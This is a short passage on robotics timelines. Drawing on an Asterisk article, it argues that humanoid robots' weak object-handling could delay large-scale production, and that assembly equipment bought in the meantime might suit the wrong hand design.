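Design comes last only if the robots to choose from already work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker argues that the humanoids on sale today are nowhere near as good as people at handling objects, and another notes that roboticists still disagree about whether the bodies or the software are at fault. If the hands need another few years of development, large-scale production of a useful robot, and the whole schedule with it, will be delayed by that long. Companies could build assembly lines and order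 machine tools in the meantime, but some of that equipment might be the wrong kind if a new hand needs different gears and motors.
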